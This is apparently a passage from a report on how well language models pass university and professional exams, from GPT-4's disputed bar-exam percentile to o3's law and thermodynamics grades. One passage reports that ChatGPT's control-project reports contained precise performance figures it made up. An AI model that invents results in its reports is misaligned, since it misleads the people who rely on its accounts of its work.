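A forecasting record can depend a lot on which claims the judges accept. In a manuscript dated 1 June 2022, Drori and colleagues reported 81.1% on a sample of 90 questions from the MATH benchmark. If Steinhardt's contest had used that figure instead of Minerva's, the forecasts would have been about 68 points too low instead of 38.

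### The bar exam and the 90th percentile

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated US bar exam "with a score around the top 10% of test takers". The result became one of the most quoted claims about the model. The bar exam is a professional exam that law graduates take to qualify as lawyers, not part of a degree. The claim drew on work by the law professor Daniel Martin Katz and his colleagues, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Did OpenAI's GPT-4 really pass the bar exam?*.

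GPT-4 scored 297 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which most US states use. That was high enough to pass everywhere that uses the exam (Tech Brew, 2024). The dispute was over the percentile, the share of a comparison group that scored lower.

Martínez (2024) checked OpenAI's figure in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* and found that a score of 297 is near the 90th percentile only when compared with people who took the exam in Illinois in February. Most law graduates first take the exam in July. Many of those who take it in February failed in July, and people repeating the exam usually score lower.

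| Comparison group | Percentile of GPT-4's score |
|---|---|
| February test takers in Illinois | about 90th |
| July test takers | 69th |
| First-time test takers | 62nd |

GPT-4's score is the same in every row. A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that 62% of first-time takers score below 297, and so does everyone who is repeating the exam. If a fraction $r$ of the test takers are repeaters, GPT-4's percentile is

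$$0.62(1-r)+r$$

This gives 69% when repeaters make up about 18% of the group and 90% when they make up about 74%. Martínez took his estimates from several sets of data, and some repeaters score above 297, so 18% and 74% aren't the real proportions. But a change in who sits the exam is enough to move the same score by more than 20 percentile points.

Martínez also compared GPT-4 only with people who passed. He told a New York State Bar Association course that first-time takers were the most accurate comparison, unless the aim was to compare GPT-4 with "an actual lawyer", which would call for comparing it with people who pass (Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* quotes him in full). Suppose 25 of every 100 first-time takers fail, all with scores below GPT-4's 297. Then 37 of the 75 who pass also scored below GPT-4, which puts it at about the 49th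 percentile of those who pass. On those assumptions, GPT-4 did about as well as the typical new lawyer.

GPT-4 did worse on the essays, which are closer to a lawyer's work. Its essays scored at about the 48th percentile of July takers, and Boing Boing's *ChatGPT not that great at bar exam after all* (2024) quotes Martínez's estimate of the 42nd percentile among first-time takers. An overall percentile hides this because good multiple-choice results make up for weaker writing.

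OpenAI's own figures had given a reason for doubt from the start. They put GPT-4 at the 90th percentile on the bar exam and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, at the 10th. Martínez pointed out that this jump was much larger than on similar exams, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*. On the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools, the gain was about 40 points.

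VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that Katz's team rejected Martínez's conclusion when he circulated a draft in 2023. February test takers are real candidates, so OpenAI's figure wasn't invented. But most people who read "top 10% of test takers" would have imagined a normal group of law graduates, and the 62nd or 69th percentile is a much better estimate for that group. A forecast that an AI would *pass* the bar exam by 2023 would be right whichever group was used, but a forecast that it would reach the top 10% would depend on the comparison group, which few forecasters would have thought to specify.

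### A C+ from markers who didn't know

A less dramatic result from January 2023 has held up better. Choi, Hickman and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT Goes to Law School*, tested ChatGPT on real final exams in constitutional law, employee benefits, taxation and torts at the University of Minnesota Law School. The exams had 95 multiple-choice questions and 12 essay questions in total.

Jonathan Choi generated the answers, which were mixed in with the students' exams. His three co-authors graded them as part of their normal marking, without knowing which were ChatGPT's, according to the University of Minnesota Law School's *Four Professors Reflect on their Globally Reported ChatGPT Experiment*. This is close to what a student would face, though an odd writing style could still have revealed which answers were ChatGPT's.

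ChatGPT took four Minnesota law school exams and passed them all with a C+ average. Its best grade was a B in constitutional law (Above the Law, *It turns out ChatGPT wouldn't be the best law student*, 2023), and it got a C− in tax (TaxProf Blog, *ChatGPT gets C plus grade on four Minnesota law school exams*, 2023). The students averaged a B+, and ChatGPT was at or near the bottom of the class (ABA Journal, *Can a chatbot earn a JD?*).

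ChatGPT passed the law exams but did worse than almost all the students. Choi and colleagues reported both the pass and the class average. Omitting either would have misled readers about how well it did, and having both makes the result easy to compare with the much better law grades that newer models have earned since.

Law exam results are also slightly better evidence of whether a system could pass a course than most exam results are, because the final often counts for nearly the whole grade. ChatGPT would probably have narrowly passed these four courses if they did not require speaking in class.

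### A checklist for a claimed pass

Five questions would have caught most of the problems above. They are worth asking before a claimed pass settles a forecast.

1. *Had the system seen the questions?* The best protection is an exam that nobody had written when the model's training ended, such as Caplan's second midterm. With older material, it helps to compare scores on questions from before and after the end of training. GPT-4 did much worse on programming-contest problems published after September 2021, for example. Near-copies can help too, because a model that has seen a similar problem can get by with shallower reasoning than a student needs, as AI as Normal Technology's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* argues. And someone should read the prompts, since an answer can leak there even if it was never in the training data.

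2. *Did people mark the answers?* An automatic marker is fine for multiple choice. For anything else, people should mark a random sample to see whether the automatic marks can be trusted. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the Minnesota markers, later worked on a study of this kind. He and five other law professors took old exams that professors had already graded, had GPT-5 grade them from the same rubrics and compared the results (ABA Journal). The MIT paper would have needed a check like this before anyone could rely on its scores.

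3. *Did the markers know which answers came from a machine?* This matters most for essays and for long calculations with partial credit, where two reasonable markers can disagree by several points. The simplest method is to mix the machine's scripts with students' scripts, as in Minnesota.

4. *How many attempts did it get, and who decided when to stop?* A system can check its own work and try again, just as a student can during an exam. It becomes a problem when the answer key decides. Trying many prompts and reporting the best one is also a kind of retry, and the choice of prompt can change a score considerably. In a presentation on evaluating language models, Narayanan and Kapoor list sensitivity to prompts as one of three main difficulties, alongside contamination and whether a test measures what people think it does. A claim should include the score on the first attempt, with a prompt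 chosen before anyone saw the test questions.

5. *Who is in the comparison group?* A pass needs only a pass mark. A percentile also needs a description of the people, including when they took the exam and whether they were repeating it. A class average is useful for the same reason.

The resolution criteria for a forecasting question can include these conditions. A waiting period would also help, because it gives other people time to examine the evidence. A month would have been enough for the MIT paper but not for the bar exam, where a year passed between OpenAI's announcement and a journal publishing Martínez's analysis.

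## 2023 to 2024: tests across whole degree programmes

After Drori withdrew the MIT curriculum paper in June 2023, there was no trustworthy estimate of how much of a degree a language model could pass. Researchers at four European universities collected better evidence in 2023 and early 2024 by testing models on assessments from their own institutions. None of them tried to get a degree awarded, so they could show at most that a model could pass the written work of a programme. Their scores are now out of date because they used GPT-4 and older models, but anyone testing a newer system would face the same problems with marking and compulsory components.

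### Fifty courses in Lausanne

The largest study, *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* (Borges, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024), used 5,579 questions from 50 courses at EPFL, a Swiss university of science and engineering. The courses came from nine bachelor's, master's and online programmes in science and computing. Lecturers volunteered the questions from past exams, assignments and exercise sessions, which avoided the permission problem with the MIT paper. About 62% of the questions were multiple choice, and the rest needed a written answer. About 30% were in French.

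The researchers put every question to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in eight ways, all simple enough for a student to copy. These are GPT-4's scores on the English questions:

| Prompt | What GPT-4 had to do | Multiple choice | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Answer directly | 51.8% | 62.4% |
| One-shot | Answer after seeing a similar question with its solution | 60.4% | 62.5% |
| Expert | Name three experts, answer as each and combine the answers | 53.4% | 67.7% |
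| Chain of thought | Reason step by step, then answer | 64.4% | 67.4% |
| Chain of thought with examples | The same, after four worked examples | 66.0% | 65.7% |
| Tree of thought | Simulate three experts who discuss the question | 63.2% | 61.8% |
| Self-critique | Look for mistakes in a step-by-step answer and revise it | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| Metacognitive | Restate the question, propose an answer, check it and confirm it | 65.0% | 63.2% |

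GPT-4 gained about 13 points on multiple-choice questions by reasoning before it answered, which fits the suggestion from Caplan's reader that GPT-4 should give its verdict last. It gained only five points on written answers, perhaps because it often writes out some working there without being told to.

The one-shot prompt resembles the method that leaked solutions in the MIT paper, since both involve searching for the most similar question. The EPFL team removed duplicate questions first, which reduces the risk of leaks. Leaks can't explain the main result, because the plain chain-of-thought prompt contained no examples and still scored 65.1% across the whole collection.

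Combining all eight answers to each question raised GPT-4's score by less than one point, to 65.8%. GPT-3.5 scored 52.2%. For multiple-choice questions, the combined answer was the option GPT-4 chose most often. For written answers, the researchers used the most common mark among the eight. For example, if two answers were correct, two almost correct and four mostly incorrect, the question counted as mostly incorrect.

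Borges and colleagues describe 65.8% as the score a user with no knowledge of the subject would get. That is reasonable for multiple-choice questions, where anyone can count which letter comes up most often. For written questions, the figure is better read as GPT-4's typical performance, because a student can't pick out the answer with the most common mark without knowing the marks.

### Why 85% is an upper bound

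The researchers also found that at least one of the eight answers was right for 85.1% of the questions. *PNAS* published the study in November 2024, and EPFL's announcement, *Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?* (2024), led with the claim that systems like GPT-4 can answer "up to 85%" of the questions correctly.

To reach 85.1%, a student would have to pick the best of the eight answers every time. The argument for using this figure is that a student may recognise a correct answer without being able to produce it, which is true of some students and some questions, but someone who can always pick the best answer probably knows the course quite well.

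Taking the best of eight answers also rewards luck, as the retries in the MIT study did. Even with eight tries instead of that study's 15, random guessing among four options would succeed about 90% of the time. GPT-4's eight answers were not independent guesses, so luck contributed less to its score. But the results for individual courses suggest that luck played a part. GPT-3.5 had a higher best-of-eight score than GPT-4 in 12 of the 35 courses with multiple-choice questions. In one computer science course with 229 such questions, GPT-3.5 got 88.2% on this measure and GPT-4 got 85.2%. When only each model's most common answer counted, GPT-4 led by 66.8% to 52.0%. GPT-3.5 probably changed its answer more often between prompts, which gave it more chances to be right.

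So 85.1% is an upper bound only for a student who chooses among these eight answers. Borges and colleagues point out that a student could spend longer on each question and correct the model along the way, which wasn't feasible in a test of 5,579 questions.

### How many courses GPT-4 would pass

The researchers also calculated what share of courses a system would pass with pass marks of 50%, 60% and 70%, because an average of 66% doesn't show this. With a pass mark of 50%, GPT-4 passed 89% of courses on their multiple-choice questions and 77% on their written ones. The multiple-choice figure fell to 68% with a pass mark of 60% and to 38% with one of 70%.

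They then grouped the courses by programme. The pass rates below include a few optional courses as well as the required ones.

| Programme | Required courses covered | Passed at 50% | Passed at 60% | Passed at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering, first year | 5 of 12 | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Chemistry, first year | 6 of 9 | 83% | 67% | 50% |
| Life sciences, first year | 7 of 11 | 86% | 71% | 57% |
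| Physics, bachelor's | 8 of 26 | 100% | 56% | 33% |
| Computer science, bachelor's | 10 of 21 | 92% | 67% | 50% |
| Computer science, master's | 5 of 10 | 100% | 83% | 50% |
| Data science, master's | 3 of 9 | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| Physics, online | n/a | 100% | 64% | 27% |
| Life sciences, online | n/a | 86% | 71% | 57% |

The nine pass rates average about 91% with a pass mark of 50% and 44% with a pass mark of 70%. (The paper's discussion section gives 91.7% and 37%, which do not match its table.) A forecast that a model would pass "most courses" by 2024 would therefore have been right or wrong depending on the pass mark, which varies between universities.

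The coverage is also thin. At the lowest pass mark, GPT-4 passed all nine courses tested in the physics bachelor's, but the tests left out 18 of the 26 required courses. Despite the study's title, its engineering programme consists of only five first-year courses.

Some of the passes are based on very few questions. Of the 42 courses with written questions, 15 had fewer than ten and two had only one. Nearly all of these were online courses, which test students mainly by multiple choice.

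GPT-4 did best on software engineering and machine learning, and worst on mathematical derivations. In one required mathematics course, it scored 36% on multiple-choice questions and 47% on written questions. A student who failed that course would normally have to retake it, even if they did well in programming.

Instructors had rated the difficulty of some bachelor's questions, and GPT-4's accuracy was 38 points lower on the "very hard" ones than on the "very easy" ones. The gap between "easy" and "hard" questions was only 11.5 points. Setting questions hard enough to stop GPT-4 would therefore also have hurt students, who mostly struggled with the same ones. GPT-4 averaged about 70% in courses with more than 300 students, where staff have the least time to watch for cheating.

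### Why projects were missing

Many EPFL courses include a lab or a project in the final grade. Borges and colleagues left these out because they have no single correct answer, which makes it hard for a program to mark thousands of responses. GPT-4 would not necessarily have failed them, and could presumably have written a passable report for some projects, but nobody tested this.

As in the Statistics 101 example, the missing part could decide the result. A system that scores 66% on everything except a project worth 30% of the course has about 46 points out of 100, just short of a pass mark of 50.

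The researchers also had to drop every question that depended on a diagram, along with duplicates and questions without a solution. They left out about 57% of the material they had collected. They think these exclusions probably raised the scores, since the models would have done worse on questions with figures.

The study also did not apply each course's own marking rules. A course might give 90% of the grade to the exam and 10% to assignments, but the study counted the questions it had without applying those weights. Some courses deduct marks for wrong multiple-choice answers, whereas the study gave those answers zero. If each wrong answer lost a third of a mark and GPT-4 got 60% right and the rest wrong, its score would drop from 60% to about 47%, turning a comfortable pass into a narrow fail.

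### GPT-4 as its own marker

The two models produced 33,904 written answers, too many for people to mark, so GPT-4 marked them, as it had in the MIT study. It compared each answer with the official solution and rated it correct (1 mark), almost correct (0.66), mostly incorrect (0.33) or wrong (0).

This time the researchers checked the marker by asking 28 members of the teaching staff from 11 courses to mark 3,732 of the same answers, without telling them which model or prompt had produced each one. At about five minutes per answer, the marking took more than 300 hours.

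Borges and colleagues report that GPT-4's average marks were only 2.75 points higher than the staff's. That figure is an average of four comparisons, two models with two prompts each. The gap was bigger when GPT-4 marked its own chain-of-thought answers, which it gave 70.9% and the staff gave 63.5%. With the metacognitive prompt, the two sets of marks were almost identical.

GPT-4's individual marks were much less reliable. On a four-grade scale, it agreed with staff on fewer than half of its own answers. It avoided the lowest grade, and gave "mostly incorrect", worth a third of a mark, to about three-quarters of the answers that people had marked wrong. In Software Engineering, it gave its chain-of-thought answers 86%, while staff gave them 62%. In Mathematics of Data, it marked its answers from metacognitive prompting 26 points lower than staff did.

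Errors in both directions partly cancel out over 50 courses, so the overall 65.8% is probably right to within a few points. A pass in any one course is less certain, because the staff's mark could easily fall on the other side of a 60% or 70% threshold. The graders thought GPT-4's answers to straightforward questions were satisfactory. On questions that needed analysis, several compared GPT-4 to a student who writes down everything related to the question's keywords in the hope of picking up marks.

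### One failed module in Krefeld

In *Performance of Large Language Models in a Computer Science Degree Program*, Krüger and Gref (2023) tested models on ten modules of the computer science degree at Niederrhein University of Applied Sciences in Krefeld, Germany. They used only each model's first response. GPT-4 became available late in the project, so they tested it on only six of the ten exams.

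| Module | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Data Science | 99.0% | 94.0% |
| Web Engineering | 98.3% | n/a |
| Interactive Systems | 96.7% | n/a |
| Numerical Analysis | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| Operating Systems | 82.4% | n/a |
| Distributed Systems | 78.5% | 95.5% |
| Software Engineering | 78.1% | 82.9% |
| Object-Oriented Application Development | 75.0% | n/a |
| Data Network Management | 51.9% | 65.4% |
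| Real-Time Systems | 29.4% | 33.8% |

The paper gives similar averages for ChatGPT (79.9%) and GPT-4 (80.2%), though a plain average of the module scores is about 78% for each. Both ChatGPT figures include two easy web modules that GPT-4 never took. On the six modules that both took, ChatGPT averaged 71% and GPT-4 78%.

Both models failed Real-Time Systems, and Krüger and Gref concluded that neither could complete the degree. The module covers software that must respond within a fixed time, such as a machine controller. Its exam has a long calculation to prove that a set of tasks will always meet its deadlines, and most steps depend on an earlier result. The models made a mistake early and carried it into later steps.

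Small chances of error add up over a long calculation, as they do over forty courses. Krüger and Gref suggested connecting GPT-4 to calculation software. Judging by GPT-5.2's mathematics result on the Tokyo entrance exam, a current model would probably pass the exam that GPT-4 failed.

The pass mark affected the results here too. Most modules required 50%, but the professors had set it at about a third in Web Engineering, Interactive Systems and Software Engineering. GPT-4's 33.8% in Real-Time Systems would have barely passed by that standard.

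The other scores may overstate the models' abilities. Krüger and Gref could test only modules whose professors agreed, and had none from the first semester. They left out some questions with diagrams and rescaled the totals. Two of the highest scores, in Data Science and Numerical Analysis, came from oral exams that they simulated in writing. The numerical analysis questions involved hardly any calculation, although calculation is the subject's main purpose.

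Bordt and von Luxburg tested models on a single exam in algorithms and data structures, copying the models' answers onto paper and mixing them with students' scripts. GPT-4 got 24 points out of 40, almost exactly the student average of 23.9. This result is a more believable measure of GPT-4's ability in 2023 than the 95% it got in Distributed Systems.

### A physics degree, module by module

Only one of the four studies, from the University of Hull in England, attempted a complete degree. In *Can ChatGPT pass a physics degree?*, Pimbblet and Morrell (2024) used GPT-4 to attempt all the exams and coursework in the 18 modules of Hull's three-year physics degree between November 2023 and February 2024. The pass mark for a module is 40%.

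They called their approach "maximal intelligent cheating". They reworded questions, split them into parts, described diagrams in words and asked for longer answers or for references, but they did not edit GPT-4's final answers. Both are university teachers, so they could often tell when an answer was going wrong, and they acknowledge that most students would do worse.

GPT-4 got full marks for some programming work and did well on problems with a single step. It was much weaker on problems with several steps, and it sometimes used the most familiar version of a formula when it needed a different one. In a question about the current in a plasma, for example, it used the school form of Ohm's law, V = IR, instead of the version for current density. Its worst written result was 20%, for planning and carrying out a night of astronomical observations. It couldn't make the observations and recommended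 using specialist software for the planning.

Hull calculates the degree mark from the second and third years, and students only have to pass the first.

| Year | Weight in degree mark | GPT-4's average | Compulsory parts it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 55% | Lab work in two modules |
| Second | 30% | 69% | Lab work in two modules |
| Third | 70% | 64% | Oral exam on the project |

Using the averages before rounding, the degree mark is

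$$0.3\times 68.5+0.7\times 63.7\approx 65$$

In the UK this is an upper second, the class below a first, and many employers ask for it. The paper appears to give the wrong mark for one second-year module, Physics of Waves and Solid State. It lists 57%, but the component marks come to 75% on the published weights. Correcting this would raise the degree mark by about one point.

However, GPT-4 would not have received the degree, because it failed the compulsory first-year lab work and so would not have reached the second year. It scored at least 55% overall in each of those lab modules because it did very well on the mathematics, but the rules require students to pass both the lab work and the mathematics.

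The final-year project also has a compulsory oral exam, and Pimbblet and Morrell gave GPT-4 zero for the whole module. The third-year average is 64% with that zero and 76% without it. Hull's regulations could allow a student to graduate despite one failed module, so the project alone might not have stopped GPT-4 from graduating, but the labs would have.

Pimbblet and Morrell marked the work themselves using the published mark schemes, knowing that GPT-4 had written all of it. They had wanted the people who set the assessments to mark it, but staff turnover and workload made this impossible. GPT-4 therefore got its upper second with help from two experts who then marked its work. The assessments also included exams that students normally sit under supervision, without access to GPT-4.

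GPT-4 did better as the degree got harder. Its final exam marks averaged about 45% in the first year, 73% in the second and 77% in the third. It failed two first-year exams, classical mechanics (36%) and electromagnetism (38%), and only the coursework brought its marks for those modules above 40%. Pimbblet and Morrell suggest as explanations that some topics have more material in the training data, or fewer ways to vary a question. The third-year exams also seem to have contained more descriptive questions, which suited GPT-4. At EPFL, GPT-4 also did better on master's courses than on bachelor's courses, and the master's courses had more questions about text and code and fewer derivations.

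GPT-4 failed a first-year mechanics exam but scored 86% on a third-year astrophysics exam. A forecaster who expected models to pass courses in the order students take them could easily have predicted from the mechanics result that third-year astrophysics was years away.

### Psychology exams with markers who didn't know

The researchers did some or all of the marking in Krefeld and Hull, and GPT-4 did most of the marking of written answers in Lausanne. At the University of Reading, the usual examiners marked GPT-4's work without knowing about the study. Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues set up accounts for 33 fictitious students in summer 2023 and submitted 63 scripts to exams in five psychology modules, for which real students submitted 1,134 (*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, 2024).

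These were take-home exams. In three modules, students had two and a half hours to answer four questions in up to 200 words each. In the other two, they had eight hours to write a 1,500-word essay. The researchers used one standard prompt for each format and submitted GPT-4's answers almost unchanged, removing reference lists and joining the pieces when GPT-4 stopped too early. When two fictitious students had the same question, the researchers generated a separate answer for each. They never discarded an answer because it was bad.

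Markers flagged four of the 63 scripts for suspected misconduct of any kind and missed the other 94%. Only two of the flags mentioned AI. With so few scripts, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 15%. The flags are evidence that markers could recognise GPT-4's writing only if they flagged real students' scripts at a rate lower than 6%.

GPT-4's grades were on average just over half a classification higher than the students', or a little over five percentage points, since a classification is ten points wide. Only 16% of student scripts scored above GPT-4's median for their module. The comparison leaves out the four flagged scripts, but omitting them can't have changed the medians much.

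Scarfe and colleagues also estimated how often GPT-4's scripts would beat those of an equal number of students. For each module, they drew random groups of students 100,000 times and compared the medians. GPT-4 won nearly every time in four modules, but only 19% of the time in the fifth, an essay exam for final-year students. The overall figure of 83.4% is roughly the average of the five modules, so it does not describe any of them well.

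The final-year result is weak evidence that advanced work was still safe from AI. The exam included only three GPT-4 scripts, too few to settle whether GPT-4 got worse as courses became more advanced. One of the three also needed a picture, for which the researchers chose a revolving door and wrote a special prompt. Scarfe and colleagues say the result fits the idea that AI struggled with abstract reasoning, but they are cautious about it because of the small number of scripts. Hull's third-year results, from a different subject, went in the opposite direction.

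Some of the 1,134 students probably used ChatGPT too, since the exams were unsupervised and AI was in the news every day. GPT-4's advantage over students working without AI could therefore have been larger or smaller than the study measured. This doesn't affect the main finding that unedited GPT-4 answers could earn good marks from examiners who treated them like any other script.

### How close this was to a degree

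| Study | Level of passing | Marking | Components left out | What stopped the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borges and colleagues | Part of the written work of nine programmes | Answer key and GPT-4, with staff checking a sample blind | Projects, labs, questions with diagrams | Some courses, especially in mathematics |
| Krüger and Gref | Exams in ten modules | The researchers, mostly with the professors' mark schemes | First-semester modules, some diagrams | Calculations in Real-Time Systems |
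| Pimbblet and Morrell | Most of the written work of one programme | The researchers, who knew that GPT-4 wrote it | A full project | Compulsory labs and an oral exam |
| Scarfe and colleagues | Take-home exams in five modules | The usual markers, who were unaware of the study | Other assessments in the degree | Nothing, though it did poorly in the final-year module |

The Hull study came closest to testing the written work of a whole programme. GPT-4 reached the pass mark in every module, leaving aside the compulsory labs and the project. But experts helped with its prompts and also marked its work, and there is no final mark for the project report. The study would not have satisfied the example forecast for this level at the start of the report, which required examiners from the department and ruled out human help. The Reading study met the marking requirement but covered only a small part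 of a degree. By the end of 2024, nobody had combined that kind of marking with a test of a whole programme's written work.

Still, a forecaster had good reason by then to think GPT-4 could pass the written part of many courses. The four studies covered different subjects and countries and had different flaws, yet GPT-4 passed most of what it was given in each. It did worse on mathematics and multi-step problems, so it was also plausible that a model trained to reason for longer would do much better.

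The results gave less clear evidence about completing a programme, because a degree depends on the worst modules as well as the average. Even with a pass mark of 50%, GPT-4 failed at least one of the sampled courses in six of EPFL's nine programmes. Krüger and Gref treated one failed exam as the end of the degree, while Hull might have excused one. None of the studies tested retakes. A forecast about a full degree therefore needs rules on failed modules and retakes.

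A better language model could overcome the obstacle in Krefeld, but Hull's lab sessions would still require someone to attend in person. Pimbblet and Morrell thought live AI assistance might one day get a student through an oral exam held by video. They suggested that a determined cheat would attend the labs and leave the other work to GPT-4, in which case a human would receive the degree.

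## 2025 to 2026: complete courses and top marks

The European studies of whole degree programmes covered many courses, but mostly tested only part of each. To find out whether a system passes a course, someone has to give it all the graded work and calculate its grade using the course's own weights. The physicist Gerd Kortemeyer did something close to this in January 2023, and ChatGPT narrowly passed. Two years later, researchers reported a B for a complete engineering course and the highest marks in the class on some exams.

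### From 55% in physics to 82% in control engineering

Kortemeyer (2023), in *Could an Artificial-Intelligence agent pass an introductory physics course?*, used material from first-year courses he had taught at Michigan State University. He gave ChatGPT 76 homework problems, the 12 multiple-choice "clicker" questions from one lecture, a programming exercise and a final exam, which stood in for all the exams. On homework it had up to five attempts, with hints from him in between, because students could get help from classmates and teaching assistants. On the exam, only its first answer counted. With the weights he considered typical for the course, its grade was

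$$0.2\times 55+0.05\times 93+0.05\times 120+0.7\times 47\approx 54.6\%$$

The terms are homework, clicker questions, programming and exams. The programming score is above 100% because ChatGPT earned a bonus for adding a graph.

That total corresponds to 1.5 on a four-point scale, which is enough for course credit but below the 2.0 average that students need to graduate. The exam alone would have earned 1.0, but the coursework, which ChatGPT did with a physicist's help, raised the grade. The labs were separate courses, so they didn't affect the result.

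ChatGPT lost many marks to arithmetic errors. It made them in 25 of the 51 numerical homework problems, and usually couldn't correct them even when Kortemeyer pointed them out. He estimated that accurate arithmetic would have raised its score to 60% and its grade to 2.0. He wrote that OpenAI might fix this in the near future, and that an AI that did as well in other courses could then graduate with a minimal grade. But less than two years before the first reasoning models came out, he thought an AI "very likely will not be able to" evaluate its own solutions.

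Other early course tests also gave poor or mixed results. *A Preliminary Exploration of the Disruption of a Generative AI Systems* (2024) reported that ChatGPT got 60.6%, a D, in one electrical engineering course and between 24% and 33% on the three exams in another. *Analyzing ChatGPT's Aptitude in an Introductory Computer Engineering Course* (Deshpande and Szefer, 2023) found that ChatGPT did well on quizzes but couldn't pass every component of the course, partly because it couldn't read or draw diagrams.

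The aerospace course in which The College Fix reported a B for ChatGPT was a much more complete test. In autumn 2024, for *The Lazy Student's Dream* (2025), Puthumanaillam, Bretl and Ornik had ChatGPT do all the graded work in AE 353, a compulsory third-year course on control systems at the University of Illinois. Control engineers design the software that keeps a machine such as an aircraft stable. Of the roughly 115 pieces of work, 92 were homework questions and the rest came from two midterms, three programming projects and a final.

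The researchers imitated a student who wants to spend as little time as possible on the course. They used the free version of ChatGPT, pasted in the questions and submitted the first complete answer. They could fix formatting and rewrite equations in standard notation, but not correct or improve anything. They tried screenshots of the questions, then typed text, then typed text preceded by the relevant lecture notes. The last method worked best, and gave these results:

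| Type of work | Weight | ChatGPT | Class average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homework | 20% | 90.38% | 91.44% |
| Exams | 50% | 89.72% | 84.81% |
| Projects | 30% | 64.34% | 80.99% |
| Total | 100% | 82.24% | 84.99% |

The weights in the table are inferred from the scores. They reproduce both totals exactly.

Both totals are a B. ChatGPT scored higher than the class on exams but lower on projects, which account for nearly 11 of the 18 points it lost. Coursework therefore lowered ChatGPT's grade here, whereas it had raised it in Kortemeyer's course.

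"Minimal effort" slightly understates the work the best method required. Someone had to choose the right lecture notes for each question, and ChatGPT got follow-up prompts or, on homework, feedback on whether its answer was correct. Students got the same feedback, so using it was fair under the course's rules. With typed questions, no notes and a single attempt, ChatGPT's scores were typically three to five points lower, which would put the total at about 79%, just below the 80% needed for a B.

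The final exam's automatically graded section consisted of homework problems with new numbers, and most of its written section came from the midterms with small changes. This reuse should have helped students more than ChatGPT, since students had worked through those problems and received the midterm solutions. When the researchers gave ChatGPT the same solutions, its score hardly changed. Contamination is harder to rule out, because the question bank had grown over several years.

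In the projects, students wrote code to control a simulated machine and a report on how well it worked. ChatGPT's code did the basic job but handled errors badly and was poorly optimised. Its reports described the method adequately, but they justified the design weakly and included precise performance figures that it made up. Puthumanaillam and colleagues attribute the low project scores to "fundamental limitations" because different prompts barely helped. But their protocol did not have ChatGPT run its controller and look at the results, which may explain why it invented figures.

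This was stronger evidence of a pass at the course level than anything from 2023. It would still not meet the conditions of the example forecast for that level, which allow only one attempt and no human operator.

### Top marks on new exams

OpenAI released o3, a reasoning model, in April 2025. A few days earlier, 90 engineering students at RPTU Kaiserslautern in Germany had taken a thermodynamics exam, which 58% of them failed. For *Superstudent intelligence in thermodynamics*, Loubet, Zittlau and colleagues (2025) gave o3 the same exam and marked its answers as they had marked the students'. In each of three runs, o3 scored above 90% and beat all 90 students, only one of whom had earned an A. Its scores were among the best the group had seen in more than 10,000 similar exams since 1985.

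The exam was new, so contamination is unlikely. The researchers used a short prompt, chosen after preliminary tests, and entered the three problems one at a time in German with their diagrams. They knew they were marking o3's work, but the exam had a detailed solution and the gap between o3 and the typical student was too wide for lenient marking to explain.

o3 made one major mistake in the third problem, which was on an unusual topic, and lost some points on plots in the second, so the statement in the paper's abstract that it "solved all problems correctly" is not quite accurate.

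In late 2024, the same group tested five models on textbook-style problems that were easier than the exam and had no diagrams. GPT-4o did best on the advanced set, with 55.2%. The group also tried o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on a single problem worth 4.5 points. It scored 0.5, 4.5 and 3 in three runs, according to their earlier paper, *Using Large Language Models for Solving Thermodynamic Problems* (2025). Within about six months, the best available model went from being unreliable on a simple problem to outscoring every student on a hard exam. Loubet and colleagues said that none of them would have believed this a year earlier.

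The marking scheme suited o3 because most of the points were for analysing the problem and setting up the right equations. A student could in principle get an A without calculating any numbers. Kortemeyer's main exam score, by contrast, counted only final answers. Other thermodynamics questions have also been harder for o3. *ThermoQA* (2026), a paper about a newer benchmark, cites a question set on which o3 scored only 82%, the best of 19 models.

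Law professors found a similar jump. In spring 2025, Andrew Blair-Stanek and six colleagues at the University of Maryland gave o3 eight of their final exams and graded it on the same curve as their students. It got three A+s, an A, an A−, two B+s and a B, according to TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025). Three semesters earlier, answers from GPT-4 Turbo, which is not a reasoning model, would have earned between a B+ and a D. ChatGPT's C+ average at Minnesota in January 2023 is an even lower starting point, though the comparison is rough because the schools grade on different curves.

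The professors could explain two of o3's lower grades. For the secured transactions exam, they had forgotten to give o3 an important part of the instructions. In administrative law, o3 relied on *Chevron*, a precedent under which courts deferred to government agencies on unclear statutes. The Supreme Court had overruled it after o3's training data ended, so o3 gave an outdated answer that every student in the class should have known to avoid.

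The Maryland marking was not fully blind. For the next round, the professors proposed that the registrar paste the AI's answers into the normal exam software and that the AI add a few spelling mistakes. This would test whether the markers could spot the AI's answers, as well as how they would grade them.

### Whether law grades have stopped rising

The Maryland group repeated the experiment in spring 2026 with GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's latest model, on its highest reasoning setting. According to TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026), the group concluded that GPT-5.5 did not noticeably outperform o3 and had arguably done worse. GPT-5.5 got two A+s, a B+ and five grades in between, which the blog lists as "three As, two As". The second "As" is probably a typo for A-minuses.

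Whether this is a decline depends on how one counts. If an A+ is worth 4.33 points, an A 4.00, an A− 3.67, a B+ 3.33 and a B 3.00, the averages are:

| Model | Exams counted | Average |
|---|---|---|
| o3, 2025 | All eight | 3.79 |
| o3, 2025 | Six, without the two explained grades | 4.00 |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | All eight | 3.92 |

GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher simple average than o3. It looks worse only when o3's two excusable results are removed, which is unfair unless GPT-5.5's results are examined just as carefully for similar excuses. Raising one B+ to an A+ would increase an eight-exam average by 0.125, about the difference between the two models. The professors acknowledged that the result could be noise.

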